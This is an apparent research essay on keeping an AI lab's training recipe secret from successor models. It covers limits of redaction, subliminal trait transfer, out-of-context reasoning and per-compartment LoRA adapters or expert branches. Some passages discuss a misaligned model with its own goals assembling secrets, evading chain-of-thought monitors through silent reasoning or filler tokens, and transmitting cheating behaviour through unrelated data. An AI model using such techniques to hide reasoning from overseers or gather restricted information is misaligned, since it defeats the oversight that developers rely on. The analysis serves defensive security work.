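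Distillation is also becoming more efficient. In *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization*, Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) let the student write most of each answer, but the teacher takes over at tokens where the two strongly disagree. One of their tests used a fictional company's internal memo to stand in for private documents. On that test, their method needed 48% fewer training tokens than distillation on the student's own answers, but its accuracy was 1.35 points lower. On the other two tests, it matched that method's accuracy with 38% and 69% fewer tokens.

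Developers can train a model on records to improve how it uses them, without aiming to teach it their contents. *Learning in a world of notes* (2026), from the AI memory company Engram, describes using reinforcement learning to make agents better at working with notes that stay in files. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, and a trained model still beat an untrained one after 23 million tokens of edits to the notes. Most of what it learned must therefore have been how to use notes in general. A developer could train a successor this way and keep the notes themselves in files, behind permissions. But Engram didn't test whether the model's weights had also retained some of the notes' contents.

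### Why redaction leaves the decisions

An optimizer agent's record might contain the line "0.0003 beat 0.001 on the Heron model, so skip the warm-up tests." Warm-up means raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training. A redactor would remove the two figures and the codename but leave "so skip the warm-up tests". A successor trained on many such records would plan optimizer studies without those tests. A competitor who asked it for a plan could notice that the tests were missing and conclude that the developer had found warm-up unnecessary.

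Choices like this can add up to a lot of information. An agent that picks one experiment out of 16 equally plausible ones reveals up to 4 bits about what it knows. Ten such choices could reveal 40 bits, enough to single out one possibility among about a trillion, even if the record contains no figures.

The standard for a perfect filter follows from noninterference. Let τ be a trajectory, s the secret and F the filter. The filter protects the secret completely only if

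Pr(F(τ) ; s) = Pr(F(τ) ; s′)

for every alternative secret s′. In words, the filtered record must look the same whatever the recipe is. An agent that knows the recipe makes different decisions because of it, so the filter would have to remove those decisions or replace them with the choices of an agent that didn't know. But the decisions are a large part of what makes the records valuable, as Gong and colleagues' results suggest. A developer can't have a record that teaches the successor to choose experiments as well as the agents did and also hides what guided their choices.

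Partial filtering is still worthwhile because it stops the successor from repeating exact figures. A developer can also limit training to routine work, such as repairing broken jobs, where few decisions depend on the recipe. Yang and colleagues' experiment with shared memory showed that code needs special care.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

A filter that checks only a record's meaning can also miss information carried by the way a model wrote it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those sequences came to prefer owls too, although the numbers didn't refer to animals. The preference passed to the student when the two models shared a base model, but not when their base models differed, as with GPT-4.1 and Qwen.

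*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) later found the effect in ordinary prose. A teacher model that favoured one animal paraphrased texts faithfully, and student models trained on the paraphrases became more likely to name that animal, by 19 percentage points for dolphins and 11 for eagles. The effect was about as large when the text contradicted the preference. This is relevant to the rewriting stage, where a model rephrases every record. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report a related effect that persisted despite all eleven data-level defences they tested.

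The condition about the base model now looks less strict. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of experiments on small models and counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than any control. This happened to 97% of students when teacher and student were the same model, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points, and to 19% when the two differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A successor built on the same base model as the agents is therefore much more exposed than one trained from scratch.

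Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to a common method of training adapters, but Tang and colleagues also produced it by training all the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) presents evidence that the student picks up a single direction in the model's internal activity, which would convey a simple preference more easily than a detailed method.

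These experiments show that traits can pass through unrelated text, but not that a technical recipe can. The closest result comes from *Beyond Owls* (2026), in which Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested whether skills can pass this way. They trained a teacher on 50,000 examples to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated prompts, with all digits removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula.

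That result depended on giving the student the teacher's probabilities for its 32 likeliest tokens at each position. A stored trajectory may contain only text, and a student trained on the text alone explained none of the variation. Text alone did improve a skill the student already had in a weak form, raising its accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. With a student from a different base model, accuracy stayed within a fraction of a percentage point of the control.

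So for the recipe, the visible decisions in the records are a much greater concern than any hidden signal. The hidden signal matters more if the agents have bad habits. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a teacher steered to cheat at chess wrote number sequences, and students trained on those numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

### What a developer can do with the delay

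A developer who trains a successor twice a year has months to inspect the data, while one who trains on live work has hours. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* likewise contrasts planned training runs, for which developers can choose the material, with learning on the job, where an agent learns from whatever work it gets.

The most reliable use of that time is to leave whole compartments out of the training set. If the set contains no record from the reward compartment, and nothing derived from one, the successor's weights don't depend on the reward design. The original argument for noninterference then holds again for that part of the recipe. To do this, the developer has to know where each rewritten lesson came from. *Discovery Foundation Models* recommends keeping the source of the data as part of each trajectory to improve training, and the same information would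 let a developer exclude a compartment. But the successor then learns nothing from that compartment's work.

Reviewing the records one by one is much harder. A single training run by Gou and colleagues used up to 61.7 million tokens of experience. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 3,100 hours to read that much, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. A model could read the records, but it would have to recognise a secret in a list of skipped experiments.

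The developer can also keep the old weights and return to them if the successor turns out to contain information it shouldn't. Reverting discards everything else the successor learned. It also works poorly if the successor has been in use for a while, because its trajectories may by then reflect all four parts of the recipe, and so may any model trained on them. A later section covers the separate problem of removing one secret from the new weights.

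All three options require a developer to give up useful training data or a better model, which developers are under pressure not to do. In April 2026 Meta announced a tool that would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its AI models. Toohey (2026) reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* that more than 1,500 people signed a petition against it, and that Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or request an exemption. Later in June the company paused the programme over a security concern, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*.

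Meta's default was to collect everything from the people it recorded unless someone objected. Agents won't object, so a developer with compartments needs the opposite default, in which a record stays out of training until someone responsible for its compartment releases it. That person would have to refuse colleagues who can point to how much the record would improve the successor.

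## Whether a model that learned the parts can assemble the whole

A successor trained on records from all four compartments may have learned every part of the recipe without reading any document that describes the whole. How much this matters depends on how well the model can combine things it learned separately.

A model can most easily assemble the whole by recalling each part and combining them in written reasoning. Silent composition is harder because the model has to combine the parts without writing any intermediate steps. Inference means working out a fact from traces of it in many training documents when no document states it.

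Suppose someone asks for a learning rate that suits the secret data mixture. With written reasoning, the model can write down the mixture first and then a matching rate. With silent composition, it has to give the rate straight away. If a redactor had removed every mention of the mixture and left only thousands of results that depended on it, the model would need inference to work out the mixture from those results. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) calls both silent composition and inference out-of-context reasoning, because the reasoning behind the model's conclusion doesn't appear in its context.

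### Recalling the parts and combining them in writing

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts, so that no model could already know the answers, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. They wrote 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and put the two facts in each pair in separate training documents. They then fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, and asked questions such as which city Russ's spouse was born in. To make sure the models learned the facts and not just the sentences, they worded each question and answer in 30 ways.

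For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the combined question and its answer, so that the models could learn how to combine facts. The test used the other 243 pairs, which appeared in training only as separate facts. All four models did well when they could reason in writing. Once a model has written that Russ's spouse is Hay, the name is in its context, and it only has to answer an ordinary question about Hay's birthplace.

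In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) used longer texts, which are closer to a laboratory's records. They trained three small models on Wikipedia articles, one article at a time, and then taught the models to write out the relevant articles from memory before answering. The models correctly answered 57% to 70% of questions that needed several articles. Recall was often the weak point. On one test, 92% of the articles an 8-billion-parameter model named were the right ones, but it got the contents of half of those wrong.

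Training a model on two related articles in one sequence, so that it could connect them as it learned, raised its accuracy from 67% to 78%. Developers routinely pack several documents into one training sequence to save computing power. If they pool records from different compartments before packing, a data record and an optimizer record could easily end up in the same sequence. Packing each compartment's records separately would be an easy precaution.

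A thief who can get the model to state each of the four parts can combine them without the model's help, and so can an insider who knows what to ask. The model's own ability to combine the parts matters more if the model is the adversary, or if an agent in one compartment starts using the whole recipe in its work without being asked.

### Combining two facts silently

When Balesni and colleagues told the same models to answer immediately, accuracy fell to chance, although the models recalled the separate facts perfectly. The team could measure the probabilities assigned to answers in two of the models, and neither gave the right city a higher probability than a random one.

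A language model passes text through a stack of layers in a fixed order. It can use the name Hay to look up a birthplace only if the layers that store the birthplace come after those that store the marriage. If this were the only obstacle, the models should still have answered about half the questions, because the layers would be in the right order by chance. The team then forced the right order by training earlier layers of Llama 3 8B on the marriages and later layers on the birthplaces, but the model failed anyway. A version with an extra training signal that rewarded it for representing the spouse internally also failed. That version learned to represent the spouse for pairs in its training data but not for new ones.

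Llama 3 8B did combine some facts silently when both had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. It also had some success when only one fact was new. In that experiment, it learned facts about invented people, such as that someone's favourite programming language was Scala, and was then asked who created that person's favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly. That is roughly a third of what perfect composition would have achieved, since it knew only about 65% of the real-world facts involved.

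### What newer models can do with well-known facts

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt tested models on questions that combine facts they know but have probably not seen together. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Without written reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions. GPT-4, a much older model, got 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-step questions, every model did little or no better than guessing. With written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 96.8% of all questions.

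Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so he counted any reply that contained reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated the results at a bit under 10%. The scores also depended on filler, a count from 1 to 300 after each question that gave the model more tokens to compute with but no information about the answer. Without it, the model scored 46% and 18%.

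OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better at such questions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still gets some of the harder ones wrong.

Models combine facts far more reliably when the facts are in the prompt than when the models must recall them. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three large open models, with reasoning switched off, on questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. It kept only questions for which the model knew every separate fact. From memory, the models answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions and at most 12% of four-step ones. With the facts in the prompt, under invented names and among 16 decoys, they answered every two-step question and at least 94% of three-step ones.

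*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* by Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) shows a similar gap for new information. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models on articles about events of 2024, then had them immediately choose one of four answers to each question. Training raised accuracy only slightly, for example from 28% to 32% for Mistral-7B. Giving that model relevant passages in the prompt raised its accuracy to 65%. They wrote each question from a single short passage, so poor recall may explain much of the gap.

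Shared memory is a more immediate danger to compartments than continual learning, because models combine facts best when the facts are in context. An agent that opens notes from two compartments has both sets in its context. If it has only been trained on those notes, it has to recall the facts before it can combine them.

### Why well-known facts combine more easily

Well-known facts usually appear in a model's training data in many contexts, including sentences that combine two of them. For example, a newspaper might mention where the president's wife was born without naming her. The facts that Balesni and colleagues tested had appeared only on their own. Two studies from 2026 suggest that this difference matters a great deal.

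Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some people, the training data also included combined statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The models correctly answered up to 78% of new two-step questions about these people. For people whose biographies contained only separate facts, accuracy never rose above 2%, even in models that recalled 97% of those facts. The models learned to combine facts silently only from combined statements that left out the friend's name, as the questions did.

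Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found that success depends on how the fact needed last appeared in training. Their small model would correctly answer a question like the one about Russ's spouse if training had already used Hay's birthplace as the final step of another combined question, even if the marriage had appeared only on its own. If the birthplace had appeared only on its own, the model would fail.

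Their explanation is that when the model learns a lone fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only pass it on. In a combined question, the lower layers find Hay, so the upper layers have to look up the birthplace, which they never learned to do. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers to look up such facts from the model's internal representation of the person, accuracy improved substantially. This may also explain why storing the birthplaces in later layers didn't work for Balesni and colleagues. Those layers had learned to start from a name in the text, but when the model doesn't write the name out, they have only an internal representation of it.

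The same explanation fits the programming-language experiment, which had a result that surprised Balesni and colleagues. The last step in that experiment was a well-known fact, such as who created Scala, that had probably appeared in many combined sentences in the model's training data.

| Study | Where the two facts came from | Correct without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues | Invented, in separate documents | Chance |
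| Karmim and colleagues | Invented, only ever stated separately | At most 2% |
| Balesni and colleagues | One invented, one well known | About 20% |
| Karmim and colleagues | Invented, about people who also appeared in combined statements | Up to 78% |
| Detkov and colleagues | Well known | 37–64% |
| Greenblatt, Gemini 3 Pro | Well known | 60% |
| Detkov and colleagues | In the prompt | 100% |

Model size complicates the comparison because silent composition seems to emerge late as models grow. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 models with up to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens each. The test prompt gave three people's birth years, said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for one of those other people's birth years. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Only the largest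 models of the standard transformer design did clearly better, at about 50%, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. These models failed even though the prompt contained all the facts they needed.

Karmim and colleagues used models with fewer than a billion parameters, so the models may have failed partly because they were small. Karmim and colleagues argue against this, reasoning that extra parameters can't supply a missing training signal. The experiments here don't settle the question, because none involved teaching separate new facts to a model as capable as today's best ones.

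A different architecture might remove the obstacle. When Zhang and colleagues had a model run the same layers twice, so that the second run could look up the remaining fact, it handled all their types of question. But Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a looped model of this kind answered almost no such questions when trained to predict every token, as language models normally are. Their own looped design succeeded for a while under that training, but its accuracy then declined.

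When the recipe first enters the weights, its parts resemble the invented facts of Balesni and colleagues. This resemblance offers some protection, but the protection probably weakens as the laboratory keeps working. First, some secrets connect directly to public knowledge. If the secret is that a certain model uses a published optimizer, the only other fact needed is which learning rates suit that optimizer, and that is well known. Second, the laboratory's own records combine the parts. The scheduling agent, which may see both the data and the optimizer compartments, might write "for the current data order, lower the rate after 90% of training" without saying what the order is. Statements of this kind taught the models of Karmim and colleagues to combine facts without writing out the steps. A developer who wants to keep the parts separate should therefore take particular care over the records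 of agents with access to several compartments.

### Inferring what no document states

Redaction removes every statement of a secret to keep a model from learning it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could recover such a fact from indirect evidence. They gave five real cities made-up names, such as City 50337 for Paris, and trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving each city's distance and direction from other known places. They left out places within 2,000 kilometres of the city and added noise to the distances. Each statement alone was nearly useless for identifying the city. Yet when asked which city City 50337 was, the model gave the right name 56% of the time on average, with no examples in its context and no written reasoning, and it could also say what people eat there.

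Four other tasks tested different kinds of hidden fact.

| Task | Training data | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but the bias showed in the model's probabilities |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed functions | A definition of each function | Correct for most simple functions, weaker on more complex ones |
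| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two functions, with no names to tell them apart | Which two functions produced the data | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden values were odd or even | The hidden values | 80% probability on the right values, on average |

The coin task is the most like research because both produce noisy results. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The fine-tuned models assigned different enough probabilities to the two answers that the team could classify 22 of the 24 models correctly. So the models had combined evidence from far more examples than a reviewer would think to read together.

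These datasets were deliberately simple, each built around one kind of hidden fact. Treutlein and colleagues described the ability as unreliable and thought models of the time were unlikely to use it in dangerous settings. The models were also poor at combining several hidden facts. When asked to apply one inferred function to the result of another, they beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the team compared them on, and both models are now very old.

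Later work has found similarly mixed results. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes models that learned relations such as a < b and b < c only in training. They usually did better than chance on questions such as whether a < c, but not consistently.

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, studied abduction, or finding the explanation that best fits an observation. They taught GPT-4o descriptions of three invented chatbots. One always answered in German, one gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and one used words that begin with vowels. They then put examples of a chatbot's replies in the context, without its name, and asked GPT-4o to name the chatbot. GPT-4o could identify the German speaker but mostly failed with the other two. After seeing replies full of words that begin with vowels, it was less likely to give the right name than before.

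For the recipe, inference is mainly a threat to redaction. Suppose a redactor removes every description of the architecture change, but the data agents' records still include how fast each experiment ran, how much memory it used and how well the model learned, all of which depend on the architecture. A successor trained on thousands of these records might work out roughly what the change is, even though each record looks harmless. Leaving the architecture compartment's files out of the training data wouldn't prevent this, because the evidence is in the data compartment's results. The developer would also have to leave out the results that depend on the architecture, which are probably most of the useful ones.

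Abduction could help an intruder who has only part of the evidence. If the successor learned about the architecture change from one compartment's records, someone in another compartment could show it a puzzling training log and ask for an explanation. The experiment with chatbots suggests that this would work for some secrets but not others, and it gives little help in predicting which.

### When failure at silent composition protects a secret

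Research agents normally reason in writing, often at length, so failure at silent composition rarely hinders them. Even with reasoning switched off, each part of a model's answer enters its context as it is written. A model writing a training script, for example, can recall the data proportions, learning rate, architecture and scoring rules one at a time, as it reaches the relevant lines. It needs silent composition only if it has to choose one part to suit another that it hasn't yet written down.

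Greenblatt's results also suggest that recalling separate facts is easier than using one fact to find the next. Without writing out its reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro gave the right sum of two numbers it had to recall 89% of the time, compared with 60% on questions where it needed the answer to one step before it could start the next.

A model's failure to combine the parts silently is more useful when someone monitors its written reasoning. Suppose a model with its own goals tries to assemble the recipe while it works in the data compartment. If it has to write down the learning rate and the architecture to combine them, a monitor can flag reasoning that mentions either one. That gives the monitor a chance to stop the agent before it acts on the combination, which a filter on finished output would not have. If the model could do the same work silently, only the result would be visible.

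This protection works only if the monitor can recognise the secret parts, so whoever runs it needs access to all four compartments, as the reviewer of a four-label note does. The written reasoning must also reflect how the model reached its conclusion. The protection is lost if a thief takes the weights, because the thief can then let the model reason at any length without a monitor.

It may also shrink over time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures silent reasoning by how long a human would need for tasks that a model completes with 50% success without written reasoning. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes, and the figure had been doubling roughly every year, though the estimate is uncertain. At that rate it would reach about seven minutes by 2028. Greenblatt's experiment with filler points to another weakness. A model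 can improve its silent reasoning by using text unrelated to the problem, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, and a monitor that searches for secret terms would find only those numbers.

If an autocomplete tool must answer immediately, the model's failure to combine facts it learned separately might help protect secrets even without a monitor. The tool could still repeat one part of the recipe, but it would be less likely to choose a learning rate that reflects a secret architecture. The developer should still test the specific model, because scores on two-step questions about well-known facts range from under 10% to 64%.

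### Judging how the parts interact

All these experiments use short facts with one right answer. Hay has one birthplace, for example, and anyone who knows the name can look it up. But the parts of a training recipe can depend on each other. The best learning rate may change with the architecture, and a reward design that suits one data mixture may fail with another.

How much judgement the recipe requires depends on how the laboratory developed it. If its agents tuned all four parts together, the recorded values already fit each other, and a model that recalls them has a working recipe. If each compartment tuned its part separately, the four best results may not work well together, and someone has to find out which settings to change, usually by running experiments. A model that had learned from the agents' records might be good at choosing those experiments, but tests of two-step questions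 don't measure that ability.

Other features of real research could make the task easier. Greenblatt expects that the information a misaligned model needs will usually be more closely associated than the unrelated facts in his questions. Data order and learning rate, for example, appear together throughout the public literature on training. But the task could also be harder, because agents' records contain contradictory results, abandoned ideas and settings that worked only for small models, whereas Balesni and colleagues gave their models clean statements of each fact in 30 wordings.

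A more direct test would use a research method unknown to outsiders, with each of its four parts kept in a separate compartment. The developer could train one model on records from all four compartments and another on records from only three, ask each to design a training run, and run both designs. The developer needs the second model because a capable model might guess the missing part from public knowledge. The test would show that the first model had put the parts together only if its design worked better than the second model's.

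## Giving each compartment its own adapter or model branch

A model can't assemble the recipe if it has learned only one of the four parts. A developer can keep the parts separate by freezing the common model and storing what each compartment learns only in that compartment's memory store and adapter. An agent in the data compartment then runs on the common model, the data adapter and the data notes, and never loads the other three adapters.

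### How an adapter changes a frozen model

The most common kind of adapter uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Normally a layer multiplies a list of numbers h by a matrix of weights W, and training changes W. With LoRA, the layer instead computes

Wh + BAh

where W stays frozen and training changes only the two smaller matrices A and B. As Shaaban and Elmahallawy explain in *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026), if W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is a small number, often 16 or 32. The product BA is as large as W, but it takes only r(d + k) numbers to describe.

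A model with 7 billion parameters might have 32 layers, each with four attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 16.8 million weights per matrix. A rank-16 adapter for one matrix has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 parameters, less than 1% as many. Adapters for all 128 matrices total 16.8 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, they take up 34 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the model.

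### Why noninterference holds again

Let θ₀ be the frozen weights, and let Δᵢ and Mᵢ be the adapter and memory store of compartment i. An agent's output is now

yᵢ = f(θ₀, Δᵢ, Mᵢ, x)

As before, compare two versions of the company that differ only in the other three compartments. The first session in compartment i starts with a blank adapter and store, so its trajectories have the same distribution in both versions. Training updates Δᵢ using only those trajectories, and the agent writes its notes from the same trajectories, so the new adapter and notes also have the same distribution in both versions. The same is then true of the next session and, by induction, of every later one.

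It depends on three conditions.

- The base model never learns from any compartment's data.
- No agent runs on a merged adapter that includes a compartment it isn't cleared for.
- Ordinary software outside the model chooses the adapter from the agent's identity, so nothing in a prompt can change the choice.

People can also break the separation by hand. If the developer notices that a training method works well in the reward compartment and uses it for all four adapters, every adapter depends on the reward compartment's results.

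Giving each compartment its own adapter also solves the labelling problem from live training. The base has no label and each adapter has only its own, so a spelling correction from a data agent gets only the data label. If the developer encrypts the adapters under separate keys, someone who steals the base and one adapter gets only one part of the recipe.

### Running four adapters on one server

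With adapters, a server can still process requests from different compartments together. It multiplies the whole batch by the shared matrix W in one operation, then adds BAh to each request's result, using that request's own A and B. This adds less than 1% to the arithmetic for each matrix, though fetching the right adapter for each request also takes time.

One proposal is to treat adapters like the key-value cache, which stores the intermediate results for text the model has already read. Each request already has its own cache, so it could have its own adapter too. Adapters are small enough to make this plausible. In the example model, the cache takes 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes per token, or about half a megabyte, so the adapter needs as much memory as the cache for 64 tokens. Many newer models have much smaller caches, but even with a cache one-eighth the size, the adapter would need no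 more memory than the cache for about a page of text.

However, this puts all four adapters in one machine's memory, so an intruder who controls that machine gets the whole recipe. RAND's level 5 allows no network between compartments, so a developer at that level would need four separate servers and would lose the savings from batching.

### Deciding access by what the server loads

*AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate adapter on pages from each of 21 websites and treated each site as a separate access category. When a query arrives, a statistical model ranks the adapters by how closely their training text resembles the query, and the system excludes any the user isn't allowed to use. The team gave the language model the first half of a document and measured its perplexity on the second half. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the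 model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Base model | User has access | User lacks access | Best two adapters mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 | 14.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 | 588 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 | 34.8 |

The second column doesn't measure leakage, because the system fell back on another site's adapter, which may predict worse than no adapter. The design provides the guarantee, because the restricted adapter took no part in the answer.

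The design also makes deletion easier. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the adapter that learned from it. Fleshman and colleagues found this up to 80 times more efficient than retraining on the whole collection.

A partitioned laboratory should leave out the component that ranks the adapters. Fleshman and colleagues fitted it on sample documents from every group, so it is shared learned state whose rankings depend on every group's data. The laboratory doesn't need it, because each agent's compartment is already known.

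In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) state the access rule more formally. A surrounding system checks the user's credentials and attaches to each query a list of permitted domains that the user can't alter. The model may answer using only the adapters for those domains and parameters that no domain's data has changed. The paper proves that its designs satisfy this rule if users can't tamper with their credentials.

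They also tested the software by loading the wrong adapter and measuring how far performance fell. With one domain active, using a wrong adapter lowered accuracy on a set of short factual questions by up to about 50 percentage points. On medical questions that the team had sorted into artificial groups, the drop was close to zero because the groups contained similar material.

### Withholding knowledge or training the model to refuse

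A developer could instead train one model on everything and teach it to refuse users who lack permission. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to unlock restricted knowledge when a user supplies a secret key. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes models that answer or refuse depending on the user's role. The role-aware models scored well, but the version that generated its own answers and refusals was about 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate than the best classifiers.

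However accurate it is, a model of this kind has the recipe in its weights and relies on learned behavior to withhold it. An unusual prompt might get the model to reveal the recipe, and someone who steals the weights can train the refusal away. Only withholding the parameters gives a guarantee. If the server never loads the reward adapter, no prompt can recover information that is stored only there. *No More, No Less* makes the same distinction between denying access through a learned policy and reducing what the model can compute.

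Shaaban and Elmahallawy combine the two approaches. They train one adapter on private data and another on a version of that data with personal details masked. A small trained network called the gate loads the first adapter if the prompt starts with a valid key and the second if it doesn't. In their tests the gate always chose correctly. Because it reads only the first token, text later in the prompt can't change its choice. But a table that matches agents to adapters would make the same choice without any training. Their threat model excludes authorised insiders and anyone who can read the adapter files, and a developer with a valuable recipe has to consider both.

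### Agents with several clearances

The scheduling agent is allowed to see both the data and optimizer compartments, so it needs an adapter for the pair. Jayaraman and colleagues compared three ways to provide one. The server can run both adapters and average their effects, or the developer can either merge them into one beforehand or train a new adapter on both sets of data. The table shows the accuracy gap between permitted and forbidden domains for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points. A larger gap means the adapters preserved more of what they had learned.

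| Method | Short factual questions | Graduate-level science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Run both adapters | 20 | 9 |
| Merge the adapters | 18 | 5 |
| Train a new adapter on both sets | 59 | 31 |

Running several adapters together failed badly with more than two domains, and merging them also worked less well as the number of domains grew. Fleshman and colleagues' results for mixed adapters suggest the same, though each of their documents needed only one adapter.

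*PermDoRA* (Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of merging adapters: plain averaging, and a method that accounts for the directions in which each adapter changes the weights. It found practically no difference between them. The overlap between two adapters' directions was also a poor predictor of how well they would work together. These results cast doubt on the common theory that adapters interfere because they change the weights in overlapping directions. The researchers suggest that the interference arises later, when the adapters' effects mix inside the network.

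Training an adapter for each combination of compartments works best, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four compartments have 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations: four single compartments, six pairs, four sets of three and one set of all four. Each compartment appears in eight of these, so the developer would train on its data eight times. Ten compartments have 1,023 combinations.

The laboratory needs only the combinations that its agents use. In the earlier example, these are the four single compartments, the scheduling agent's pair and the pre-training agent's set of three.

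| Adapter | May learn from sessions that used |
|---|---|
| Data | Data |
| Optimizer | Optimizer |
| Architecture | Architecture |
| Reward | Reward |
| Scheduling | Data, optimizer, or both |
| Pre-training | Any of data, optimizer and architecture |

The developer would train on the data and optimizer material three times each, the architecture material twice and the reward material once, for a total of nine times instead of four. Lessons can move only down the table. If the scheduling agent discovers how the learning rate should vary with the order of the text, the developer may train the pre-training adapter on that finding, but not the data or optimizer adapters.

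Both teams tested whether an auditor can tell which adapter is active from the model's confidence on that adapter's training data, but they drew opposite conclusions. Jayaraman and colleagues usually could tell, and took this as evidence that access control was working. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues succeeded less often, though still more often than chance, and concluded that their method does not provide strict isolation. The test shows that an adapter retains traces of its training data, which is a leak only if anyone other than cleared agents can load the adapter.

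### Whole branches in place of small adapters

A compartment with a lot to learn might need more than a small adapter. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) gives each data owner a much larger set of weights. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has several parallel sub-networks, or experts, and a router chooses which ones process each token. Each owner starts with the same public 7-billion-parameter model, copies the relevant part of each layer, and trains only that copy on private data. The public expert and the attention layers stay frozen so that separately trained experts still work together.

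Adding seven private experts raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4. Anyone can remove an expert without retraining. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks.

In a smaller test with four experts, Shi and colleagues also measured how separation affected performance. Their model scored 47.8, compared with 51.5 for one trained on all the data together with about twice the computing power. With equal computing power, the jointly trained model was trained on only half the data and scored 46.3.

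An expert can still leak its training data to anyone allowed to use it. The team gave models the opening of each of 10,000 mathematics documents and asked them to continue it. This recovered 0.7% of the documents from a model that included the mathematics expert, and 0.1% from a model not trained on them.

The router may also leak information. Each expert's entry in the router starts as the average embedding of the owner's documents, where an embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that sharing this entry reveals the average, which could give away something about a secret data mixture. An optional last step tunes all the entries together, using public documents that resemble each owner's private ones. After this tuning, if the developer removes an expert, the other entries may still carry a faint trace of it. Skipping the tuning gives a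 stricter guarantee of removal and lowered the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

But skipping joint training has another drawback. Each expert learns only when to take over from the public one, so the scores of separately trained experts aren't comparable, as *DistMoE* (2026) notes. This wouldn't affect an agent with one compartment's expert, but it could affect the scheduling agent, whose router would have to choose between two.

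### Can a separate part hold what an agent needs to learn?

The example adapter should have more than enough capacity to store the one-page recipe. At the earlier estimates of 0.8 to 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold between about 800 and 3,800 copies. Researchers measured those capacities by training all of a model's weights, so an adapter may store less per parameter.

Fleshman and colleagues trained each adapter on more than 50 million tokens on average, and after ten passes the adapters predicted their training documents very well. When the team kept training one adapter on new months of news, the adapter soon lost much of what it had learned about the first month. Retraining on all the months together worked better, though the adapter's fixed size was still a limitation. Training a new adapter for each month avoided forgetting, but answering a question that draws on several months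 of news would require mixing adapters, which works poorly.

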